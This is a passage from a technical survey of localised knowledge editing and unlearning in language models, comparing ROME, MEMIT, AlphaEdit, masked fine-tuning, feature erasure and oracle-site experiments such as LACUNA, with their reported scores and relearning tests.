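C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a text sample, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. For a single fact, this formula gives ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁. Raising the weight makes s smaller, so the edit is weaker and changes the outputs for other keys less.

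MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), which causal tracing had identified as important. The researcher finds a target vector for the subject's last token after layer 8, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The program recomputes the activations after each step because every edit changes the input to the layers above. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't assume that one layer holds the fact, but it still assumes that the subject's key in a known range of MLP layers controls the answer.

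After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the inserted answer in 98.9% of cases, and its neighbourhood score had fallen from 83.5% to 73.7%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left every score at about 50%, which is what choosing randomly between the two answers would give. The sport an athlete plays, which many unlearning experiments use, was among the harder facts to edit. On these facts, MEMIT gained generalisation to paraphrases but lost specificity.

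Making many edits in one batch does less harm than making the same edits in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J one by one, and the neighbourhood score declined continuously, as it did with ROME. MEMIT lost about a third as many of the earlier edits as ROME did. The difference between batch and sequential editing matters for unlearning because deletion requests may arrive over months.

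### AlphaEdit and the null space

ROME and MEMIT allow some change to the values a layer returns for other keys, but try to minimise it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this change by restricting the update to the null space of the keys to be preserved, which consists of the directions at right angles to all of them. An update that acts only on those directions leaves the values for the preserved keys unchanged.

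To find the directions, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero is a direction that none of the keys in K₀ uses. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U, P = UUᵀ is a projection that keeps the part of a vector in the null space and discards everything else. Replacing Δ with ΔP gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

because PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit then needs no separate term to protect K₀. It fits the new values, penalises large updates, and adds a penalty for disturbing facts that earlier edits inserted. For a first edit of one fact, the solution simplifies to

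ΔP = r k₁ᵀP / (1 + k₁ᵀPk₁)

The formula resembles ROME's, with P in place of C⁻¹. ROME shrinks the parts of an edit that lie along directions many keys use, while AlphaEdit removes them. AlphaEdit therefore cannot change a fact whose key k₁ lies entirely within the directions of the preserved keys, because Pk₁ = 0.

The equation covers only the keys in K₀ and their linear combinations. Suppose keys have three coordinates and every sampled key has zero in the third, so that P keeps only the third coordinate. If the edited key is k₁ = (1, 0, 1) and we ignore the penalty on large updates, then Δ = r × (0, 0, 1). This edit doesn't change the output for the sampled key (0, 1, 0) or for (2, −1, 0), even if the second key was never sampled. But it changes the output for an unsampled benign key at (0, 1, 0.5) by 0.5r, half the change it makes to the output for k₁.

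K₀ comes from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, so a benign fact is protected only if its key resembles a combination of their keys. Names and topics that are rare in Wikipedia are presumably the least protected. Even for the sampled facts, protection is approximate because the equation above does not hold exactly. The layers have far fewer than 100,000 dimensions, so there is rarely a direction that none of the sampled keys uses. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, which lets the update act on directions that the sampled keys use very little.

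The results are consistent with this limited guarantee. The table shows Fang and colleagues' scores on CounterFact for LLaMA3-8B after 2,000 edits made in batches of 100.

| Method | Prefers the inserted answer | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is much better than the older methods on both measures, and the model's scores on six general language tasks held up after 3,000 edits. But its score on neighbouring facts, the ones most like the edited facts, fell by more than 21 points. Either the keys for these facts lie partly outside the sampled directions, or the approximation lets through enough change to affect them.

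Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had fallen to about 50% on both the inserted answers and the neighbours. They suggest that the null space may fill up, since it has a limited number of dimensions and is computed only once. However, a full null space would not explain why GPT-J was back at 97.8% on the inserted answers by 10,000 edits, and they leave open whether that recovery is real. The edited models also produced incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, possibly because of a fault in the released code.

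AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3. Gemma-2-2B preferred the inserted answer only 45% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that rescales the MLP output after the edited matrix, W. AlphaEdit's derivation assumes that a change to W reaches the residual stream unaltered, so it does not hold for a model with this step. The failure on Phi-3 is harder to interpret because that model scored near chance before any edit.

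### Using an edit to remove a fact

These formulas all replace one value with another, so a researcher using them for unlearning has to choose what the subject's key should return instead, perhaps a value that leads the model to decline the question. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) counts ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit among the localise-first approaches to unlearning and cites evidence that these three work well for it. But in its own tests on known storage sites, current unlearning methods were imprecise.

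An edit of this kind can leave the fact accessible in other ways. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction. A model that no longer answers "Seattle" when asked about the Space Needle may still answer "the Space Needle" when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing both takes two edits. Edits also often fail to affect reasoning that relies on the fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on 61.5% of direct questions but only 12.5% of questions that needed the edited fact as one of several steps. If removal behaves in the same way, a model might not answer a direct question but could still use the fact in multi-step reasoning.

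### Masked fine-tuning

Masked fine-tuning makes no assumption about keys and values. The researcher computes the gradient of an ordinary unlearning loss, such as NPO, and multiplies it by a mask before each step:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest. It can select whole layers (as in the athlete experiments by Guo and colleagues), single value vectors (as in the comparison by Lee and colleagues), or individual weights. The training program must also turn off weight decay, which routinely shrinks all weights, for the weights where the mask is 0. Otherwise they would shrink even with a gradient of zero.

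Masking individual weights is awkward in large models because the program must compute every gradient before discarding most of them. Boglioni and colleagues made masking practical for a 7-billion-weight model by packing up to 32 masks into one 32-bit number per weight. They use the masks to store data in chosen weights, but the same operation can restrict an update that removes data.

In their method MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues first score the model's connections with a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit (10,000 of them in GPT-2 XL). They then train low-rank (LoRA) modules on every weight matrix that appears in the circuit and use a mask to prevent changes elsewhere. Because the update applies to whole matrices, it can also alter connections outside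 the circuit.

The task was editing, with multi-step questions as the main test. On GPT-2 XL, MCircKE answered 49.0% of these correctly, compared with 25.6% when the same kind of training could change the full model. To check for side effects, Zhao and colleagues measured how far scores moved on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning:

| Method | Change on MMLU (%) | Change on CommonsenseQA (%) |
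|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the full model | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| ROME | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| MCircKE | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Restricting the training reduced the drift on both tests, but the differences among the localised methods are tiny. MMLU and CommonsenseQA also contain few questions about neighbours of the edited facts, a weakness that Meng and colleagues found in zsRE. The experiment therefore gives some support for masks in editing, but provides little evidence about benign facts close to a forget set.

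A mask keeps the unselected weights exactly as they were, but the update can still affect a benign fact whenever its prompt uses a selected weight, because every token passes through every MLP layer. With a mask over value vectors, a benign prompt avoids this only if it barely activates the selected ones. Suppose a mask covers a random 10% of a layer's 4,096 value vectors, about 410. A prompt that activates a tenth of the layer, the low end of what Geva, Schuster and colleagues observed, would still use about 41 vectors that the update could change. A good localiser should reduce this overlap for unrelated prompts, but perhaps not for related ones, so some methods also filter the update using gradients from the retain set.

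### Erasing vectors and features

The most direct way to remove a fact is to overwrite a value vector with zeros or noise. This assumes the vector mainly stores the unwanted knowledge. If it doesn't, every benign prompt that activates the vector loses the vector's contribution too. This may be why unrelated answers got worse when Chen, Cao and colleagues erased the knowledge neurons for every phrasing of a fact.

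Yihuai Hong and colleagues built a benchmark called ConceptVectors, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, from value vectors that each belong to one concept. To find these vectors, they multiplied value vectors by the model's output matrix, which turns each one into a ranking of words, and kept those whose top words clearly concerned a single subject. They also checked that damaging each vector impaired the model's answers about that subject. The benchmark covers hundreds of concepts in two open models.

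Hong and colleagues' benchmark tests whether unlearning changes the vectors associated with a concept. They found that existing methods hardly altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running, which is evidence that the knowledge remained. Damaging the vectors directly did remove knowledge of the concept, and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. But a changed vector wouldn't prove that the knowledge has gone, since the model may have copies elsewhere. The benchmark also selects vectors that are unusually easy to read, so the results may not extend to facts that a model spreads over many vectors.

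Sparse autoencoders offer a way to handle knowledge that does not have a vector to itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of many thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction, and some correspond to recognisable topics. If d is the direction of an unwanted feature, with length 1, a researcher can stop an MLP layer from writing along it by replacing W with

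W − d dᵀW

For any key k, the layer's output then changes by −d(dᵀWk), which removes whatever the layer used to write along d. Erasing a feature therefore disturbs benign facts whose values contain that feature, whatever their keys, whereas a ROME edit disturbs benign facts whose keys are similar to the edited one. For example, removing a "basketball" direction to make a model forget one player would affect what the layer writes about all basketball players. Erasing features is thus better suited to whole topics than to single facts, and it is guaranteed to leave the layer's output exactly unchanged only for facts whose values don't use the erased direction.

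Evidence is mixed on whether changing a model's feature activations can remove knowledge without side effects. In 2024, Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried this on hazardous biology questions, changing the activations while the model ran and leaving its weights alone. Setting a feature to zero did little, so they had to use negative values. Changing a single feature removed some of the knowledge with few side effects outside biology, but changing several at once caused side effects similar to RMU's or worse.

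PISCES, a 2025 method by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, edits the weights instead. It breaks MLP vectors down into features, identifies those that belong to a concept, and removes them. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the erased concept fell to as low as 7.7%. Compared with earlier erasure methods, specificity improved by up to 31% and resistance to relearning by up to 38%. These figures are best cases, and PISCES was only modestly better than earlier methods at making the models forget.

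## Does it matter which stage of recall is changed?

Methods that locate a fact before editing it assume that the best weights to change are the ones that store it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for causal tracing and found that the tracing scores were almost no help in choosing a layer to edit. Guo and colleagues later found more support for localisation. They located the lookup stage by a different method, changed only that stage, and used harder tests of whether the old answer had gone.

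### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine different layers separately, and calculated a rewrite score for each edit:

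rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the inserted answer. An edit that raises p from 2% to 51% scores 0.5, because this is half the largest possible increase.

Hase and colleagues found that facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should be if causal tracing finds the right place to edit. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

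The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variance must therefore come from the lower scores at that layer, which left little for the tracing effect to explain. Success on paraphrased prompts varied more within each layer, so tracing could have explained more of it. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in those scores, but adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

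Inserting a false answer is also a different task from removing a true one, so the team tried several other objectives. Fact erasure, the closest to unlearning, lowers the probability of the correct answer. Fact forcing, which they designed to resemble causal tracing, requires the model to give the correct answer even though noise has corrupted the subject. The table shows the share of variance in rewrite scores that each statistical model explained.

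| Objective and method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false answer, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fact erasure, ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fact erasure, MEMIT | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Fact erasure, fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact forcing, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The 3.2-point gain for fact forcing was the largest in any combination. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE questions, and with a localiser that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. The results also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which makes it unlikely that every edit succeeded simply because every layer held part of the fact.

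Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. This would explain why an edit at layer 6 works for facts that causal tracing places at layers 16 to 20. One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that transformer layers are not interchangeable, and swapping them badly damages a model.

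These results count against using causal tracing to choose a layer, but they are less informative about localisation in general. The rewrite score measures only whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. A model could pass this test and still store the old answer where a different kind of question would retrieve it.

### Why changing lookup might last longer

Suppose that after lookup an athlete's vector is n + b, where n represents the name and b is a direction that means "basketball". The model uses one set of components to extract the sport when it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and a partly different set when it answers a multiple-choice question. If an update changes only the first set, b is still in the vector, and the model can still answer the multiple-choice question correctly. If the update instead stops the lookup layers from adding b, neither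 set can extract the sport.

The same reasoning applies to relearning. Extraction components serve many athletes at once, so retraining on a few of them could repair extraction for all the others. Lookup, by contrast, has to connect each name with its own sport, so retraining on half of the athletes should do little for the other half if the update removed those connections.

Guo and colleagues therefore predicted that output tracing would lead to fragile edits, since it tends to select extraction components. The prediction depends on lookup being the only source of the fact, but attention heads may also store it, or other layers may be able to supply it.

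### How Guo and colleagues compared the stages

Guo and colleagues' comparison, published at ICML in 2025, covers Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and most results are averages over the three. Their sports data contain 1,567 athletes. In one task, they chose 16 or 64 athletes at random and replaced each one's sport with one of the other two. The golf edit and the unlearning task mentioned earlier each covered all the athletes in one sport. The researchers also replaced the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact facts at once, or to 64 in four successive batches.

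Probes placed lookup for the athletes in roughly layers 2 to 8. On CounterFact, whose facts are more varied, path patching in Gemma-2-9B selected layers 3 to 5, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17, so lookup extended much deeper into the model. The selected MLPs contain 1.13 billion weights, about an eighth of the model, even when the aim is to edit only 16 facts.

Guo and colleagues trained the same number of weights for lookup, output tracing and a random selection of components. They also ran two baselines to test whether the choice of layers mattered, one training every MLP and the other training every weight in the model. Each update combined a loss on the facts to change with ordinary training losses on other facts and on general text.

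The best learning rate depended heavily on which weights they trained. They tuned it separately for lookup, causal tracing and unrestricted training, without using the robustness tests to choose it. The other baselines used the settings of whichever of the three was most similar, so some may have done slightly worse than they could have.

### Transfer to multiple-choice questions

Whichever localisation was used, the model gave the new answers almost perfectly on the training prompts, so these prompts can't be used to tell which stage is the better target. This result fits those from ROME, which could insert an answer at nearly any layer.

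After the team edited the 16 or 64 athletes, models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport on multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with any other localisation. The lead was small when the team changed all the athletes in one sport to golf. Editing lookup also worked best on CounterFact, where dividing the 64 edits into batches made them transfer slightly better.

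The 40-point lead measures how often a model adopts a new answer, but unlearning requires the model to lose the old one. The table shows results for removing basketball from Gemma-7B. Its first two columns of figures give accuracy on the basketball players, so lower is better.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
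| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching gave the clearest example of suppression. The model never gave the right sport in the original wording but still chose it in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. With lookup training, it chose the right sport in 11.0% of them, although training all the weights came within nine points of that figure.

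In an earlier version of the work (2024), Guo and colleagues gave comparable figures for editing, with one model per task. After edits to 16 athletes in Gemma-7B, the model still chose the old sport in 10.8% of multiple-choice questions with lookup training, 15.5% with unrestricted training and 94.5% with causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding figures were 29.5%, 41.1% and 48.1%. Lookup training had the lowest rate in both tests, but on the athletes, training the whole model without locating anything achieved most of the same improvement over causal tracing.

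The basketball results also don't clearly show whether the model has lost the knowledge. The questions offer four sports, so a model that knew nothing about the athletes would score about 25% by guessing. A score of 11.0% suggests that the model avoids the correct option. Every athlete in this forget set plays basketball, so a model could appear to have forgotten them by never choosing basketball. Editing athletes from all three sports avoids this problem, because no single sport is the correct answer for all of them.

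### Relearning

For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models for 20 steps on the true sports of half the altered athletes, using LoRA modules throughout the network, and tested them on the other half. In the models edited using causal tracing, as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned, compared with about 20% in those edited using lookup.

This is good evidence that the causal tracing edits were shallow. It is weaker evidence for targeting lookup, because the unrestricted, all-MLP and random baselines were all competitive with it. If editing randomly chosen components resists relearning about as well, the result may depend less on changing lookup than on not concentrating the update in the components that output tracing selects.

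The test was informative only for editing individual athletes. When the team had changed a whole sport to golf, retraining fully restored the original answers for every localisation, but the model could reasonably generalise from half the basketball players to the rest. On CounterFact, retraining restored no more than 7% of the answers for any localisation. Those facts are largely unrelated, so retraining on one half might not restore the other even if the knowledge were still present. Guo and colleagues conclude that the test was not strong enough for CounterFact.

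They also tried an attack that leaves the weights unchanged. They optimised a soft prompt (a set of artificial token vectors) to recover the answers for half of the forget set, then tested it on the other half. In most cases it recovered little. The exception was athlete editing in Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy rose above 60% for output tracing but stayed below 40% for lookup, for training all the MLPs and for training all the weights.

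### What probes found at each layer

To test whether the original sport was still in the athletes' vectors, Guo and colleagues trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to edited ones. After output-tracing edits, the probes identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in some early layers, even though the model no longer gave it as an answer. After lookup edits, the probes identified the original sport less often at every stage and the new one earlier, and accuracy for the original sport fell fairly steadily to zero in later layers.

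The pattern was clearest in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, training all the MLPs, a random selection of MLPs, or the whole model was competitive with training the lookup layers.

Part of the contrast follows from how a transformer works. An update to layer 20 cannot affect a vector at layer 8, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a localiser selects mostly later components, a probe on the early layers will still find much of the original information. The team had also used the rise in probe accuracy to choose the lookup layers, so changing those layers was likely to affect the probes. The multiple-choice questions are a more independent test.

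Even so, the probe results show that a model can stop giving an answer while the information remains available inside it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports the same problem in work on removing whole classes, where methods can bring accuracy on the forget set to 0% but leave the information fully restorable because they change the output and not the intermediate representations.

### Routes that a lookup edit can miss

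A lookup edit may fail on multi-step questions, as ROME's edits often did. To answer "Which country hosts the league that this athlete plays in?", a model must first retrieve the league and then look up the country that hosts it, probably in deeper layers. *Locate-Then-Edit for Multi-Hop Factual Recall Under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that editing knowledge used at different stages of the reasoning considerably improved performance on such questions. Editing only the first lookup might therefore leave a fact available when its subject appears as an intermediate step.

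Attention in later layers can also bring back the original answer after an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edited models that still produce the original fact in some contexts. They traced this partly to the vector at the subject's last token in earlier layers and partly to attention in later layers. The first cause is a reason to change lookup, but the second suggests that changing only lookup could leave some of the knowledge in the model.

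Guo and colleagues do not test for either problem. Their experiments use simple facts that link one subject to one answer, and their largest set of individually chosen facts contains 64. Finding the lookup layers also takes a lot of manual work. Neither probing nor path patching would transfer directly to a paragraph describing a procedure, because it has no obvious subject token or single answer.

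### Which weights an update uses

The experiments described so far train a similar number of weights for each localisation, but an update might use only a few of them. To control for this, Guo and colleagues trained masks that set individual weights to zero and left the rest unchanged, then compared masks of equal size.

The output-tracing masks needed fewer weights to stop the model naming basketball on the original prompt, but only the lookup masks still worked on multiple-choice questions. This is consistent with extraction being an easy place to block an answer and lookup being a better place to remove it. On CounterFact, however, masks of equal size did not differ significantly on paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

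The masks also show which weights training removes when it can change any of them. For 16 CounterFact facts, with about 6 million weights set to zero, unrestricted training removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. With attribution patching, the figures were 0.60% and 0.12%. Training with an ordinary unlearning loss may therefore change extraction more than lookup unless the researcher prevents it, perhaps because the extraction heads affect the answer so directly.

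Guo and colleagues say that causal tracing also affects extraction more than lookup, but in its case the difference is slight. The causal tracing mask removed 0.11% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.15% in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing may therefore have done poorly on the athletes for some other reason, such as leaving too much of the lookup mechanism unchanged.

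### Side effects

According to the published abstract, changing lookup also reduces side effects compared with the baselines. In the early results for 16 athletes, the MMLU score was 61.1% after lookup training and 57.3% after unrestricted training, but 61.3% with causal tracing and 61.4% with random components. Those last two methods changed far fewer answers, which may be why they did so little damage.

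The CounterFact results allow a fairer comparison, since every method removed all 16 original answers on the training prompts:

| Weights trained | MMLU | Correct on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| Causal tracing | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Attribution patching | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Random components | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| All MLPs | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| All weights | 68.2% | 74.6% |

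The methods score almost the same on MMLU, and the small advantage over unrestricted training seems to come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the lookup components. Training the lookup components did slightly worse on neighbouring facts than training random components or the whole model.

The later results, averaged over three models, are more favourable to lookup edits, which caused the fewest errors on neighbouring facts, although Guo and colleagues describe the other methods' side effects as only slightly greater. The measure also changed between versions. The later one counts how often a model gives the inserted answer to a neighbouring question, so it misses cases where the model loses the correct answer without adopting the inserted one.

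Lookup could be a worse target if changing it damages other facts about the same subject. The lookup layers add many attributes to a subject's vector, so changing them to remove an athlete's sport might also affect the athlete's nationality or date of birth. Hase and colleagues measured something similar. They had GPT-J describe each subject before an edit, then checked how well the edited model predicted those descriptions. Editing later layers generally harmed these predictions less than editing earlier layers. Guo and colleagues tested other athletes, neighbouring facts and general knowledge, but not other facts about the edited athletes.

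Causal tracing predicted side effects no better than it predicted successful edits. In the ROME experiments on GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 1.1% of the variance in damage to neighbouring facts, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 1.5%. This analysis tested whether the location of the edited fact predicts damage, but did not measure whether the neighbouring fact depends on the same components.

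Guo and colleagues' averages cannot answer that question either. In the early experiment with 16 athletes, the model still gave the correct sport for 97.0% of the other athletes after lookup training, compared with 89.0% after unrestricted training. If mechanism overlap predicts side effects, the 3% of athletes it got wrong after lookup training should share more of their lookup mechanism with the 16 edited athletes than the other 97% do. Testing this would require measuring damage and overlap for each athlete separately.

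## Would unlearning improve if the storage site were known exactly?

With oracle localisation, researchers can test localised unlearning without relying on a localiser. They choose which weights will store the forget set, train it into those weights alone, and then restrict the unlearning update to the same weights. Chang and colleagues planted memories in much this way to evaluate localisers. Two later studies planted facts to test unlearning itself, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

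### The planted site against a random one

Lee and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) added information about some of TOFU's invented authors to a model and then tried to remove it.

1. They trained the model on 90% of the TOFU questions, letting every weight change. This model has never seen the forget set, so it is what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random from the whole model and trained only those on the remaining questions. This was enough for the model to learn the answers about as well as it would have with every weight free to change.
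3. They ran the same unlearning method twice from that point. The oracle run could change only the value vectors that had learned the forget set, and the random run could change only a different 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, using four objectives: NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Weighted gradient ascent pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most confident about, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

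Lee and colleagues measured the model's knowledge of an answer by finding the shortest opening of that answer from which the model could complete the rest correctly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They then blended the weights of the starting and unlearned models in steps of 5%, which gave a curve of retention against forgetting. The table shows the area under that curve, where higher is better.

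| Objective | Llama, random site | Llama, oracle site | OLMo2, random site | OLMo2, oracle site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle site did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in four. On the other measure, which compares forgetting once general performance has dropped to 95% of its starting value, it did better in five of eight. All the p-values were above 0.3. High p-values do not prove that the sites are equal, but the largest gap between them is only 0.007, while on OLMo2 the choice of objective changes the area by as much as 0.2.

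The same study tested WAGLE, MemFlex and a method that ranks value vectors by the size of their activation. Random selection beat all three on both measures and both models. On OLMo2 it led by 0.040 to 0.074, several times the largest gap in the oracle experiment. A localiser can therefore make the trade-off worse than random selection does, perhaps by choosing value vectors that questions about the other authors also activate strongly.

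### How a different site can cancel the same fact

An MLP layer adds up many value vectors, so a change to one can cancel a change to another. Suppose training stores a fact by adding d to value vector 1, and that a forget prompt activates value vectors 1 and 2 with coefficients 1 and 0.5. Subtracting d from vector 1 undoes the training. Subtracting 2d from vector 2 has the same effect on this prompt, because

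1 × d − 0.5 × 2d = 0

The two repairs differ on other prompts. After the change to vector 2, a rewording with coefficients 1 and 0.25 would still receive half of d. A benign prompt with coefficients 0 and 0.5 never used the fact, but its output would change by −d. An update that adjusts thousands of value vectors may keep both kinds of error small on the prompts in a test, but the original change to vector 1 would still be in the weights.

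Lee and colleagues tested whether the oracle site had failed to help only because the four objectives don't specify what the value vectors should become. On Llama, they instead trained each MLP layer directly to reproduce the outputs of the model from step 1. Updates at the random site matched those outputs about as well as updates at the oracle site did. They conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on one particular set of weights.

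Step 2 had changed only the value vectors in the oracle site, so restoring their earlier values would have recreated the model from step 1 exactly. None of the objectives came close to this, because the location of the changed weights does not determine what their earlier values were.

### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion using LACUNA, a set of models with synthetic personal data in known weights. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. Each person had an email address, birth city, phone number, driver's licence number and other details. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in most of the network. The models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, then continued their original training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's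 group, while ordinary text could change any weight. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise the data well enough to be usable.

The forget set comes from three groups and the retain set from three others, so the two sets have separate weights. For each of the four kinds of data, the team kept only people for whom the model could already state every detail, with 100 to forget and 100 to retain.

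To measure how precisely each unlearning method targeted the forget groups' weights, the team scored every weight by how far the method had changed it, or by whether the change reversed the original training. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget groups' area scores higher than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reported the most favourable version of the score for each method.

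They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO against an oracle that uses gradient difference and can change only the forget groups' weights. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicts.

| Method | AUC, 1B | Still correct, 1B | Still correct, 7B | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
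| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The oracle's high AUC is guaranteed because it can change only the forget groups' weights. The other methods' low scores are more informative. SimNPO removed most of the answers it was meant to forget, but its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored them, with an AUC between 0.512 and 0.516 for every kind of data and both model sizes.

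On the 7-billion-weight model, MemFlex unlearned the email addresses as thoroughly as the oracle and lowered the MMLU score by the same amount, although its AUC was no better than chance. It preserved the retained answers less well. The model still ranked their tokens first, but the probability it gave to a whole answer was close to zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

### What returned after retraining

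LACUNA tests relearning by retraining the unlearned model on personal data about people outside the forget and retain sets. Boglioni and colleagues then ask the model about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times, and count a leak if any attempt produces the right answer. The retraining changes only the last two layers, which they had kept free of the planted data. Leaked details therefore probably come from information that unlearning left in the earlier layers, although the model could occasionally guess an email address from a person's name.

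For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. The team takes this as evidence that precisely targeted updates erase the data, while imprecise ones tend to hide it.

Phone numbers and driver's licence numbers are an exception. On these fields, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did, despite an AUC of only 0.512 to 0.516. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers on the 7-billion-weight model, which the team does not explain. Neither method should have done so well if lasting removal required precise targeting. These numeric fields are the hardest to guess, so they provide the clearest test of whether the data survived.

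SimNPO and the oracle tended to leak the same people's details, and for driver's licences the overlap was complete. Some data may be hard to remove wherever in the model the update acts, but the sets of leaked profiles were small. The larger model leaked less overall, but Boglioni and colleagues do not know whether it had forgotten more or the test was too weak for a model of that size.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

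| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site of the forget set | Random 10% of value vectors | Random 15% of individual weights |
| Site of the retain set | All weights | A separate 15% of weights |
| Compared with the oracle | Same objective at a random site | Other methods with other objectives |
| Retain data during unlearning | None | Used by the oracle and SimNPO |
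| Main evidence for or against the oracle | Retention at each level of forgetting | Final scores and a relearning test |

The choice of comparison matters most. Lee and colleagues changed only the site. In LACUNA, the oracle also differs from SimNPO in its objective, the relative weight it gives to the forget and retain sets, and the number of weights it can change. Boglioni and colleagues do not report running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size, so the oracle's advantage might come from knowing the site, changing fewer weights or using an objective that suits this task. Guo and colleagues' relearning test on athletes shows why this control is needed, since their random selections resisted retraining about as well as the lookup layers.

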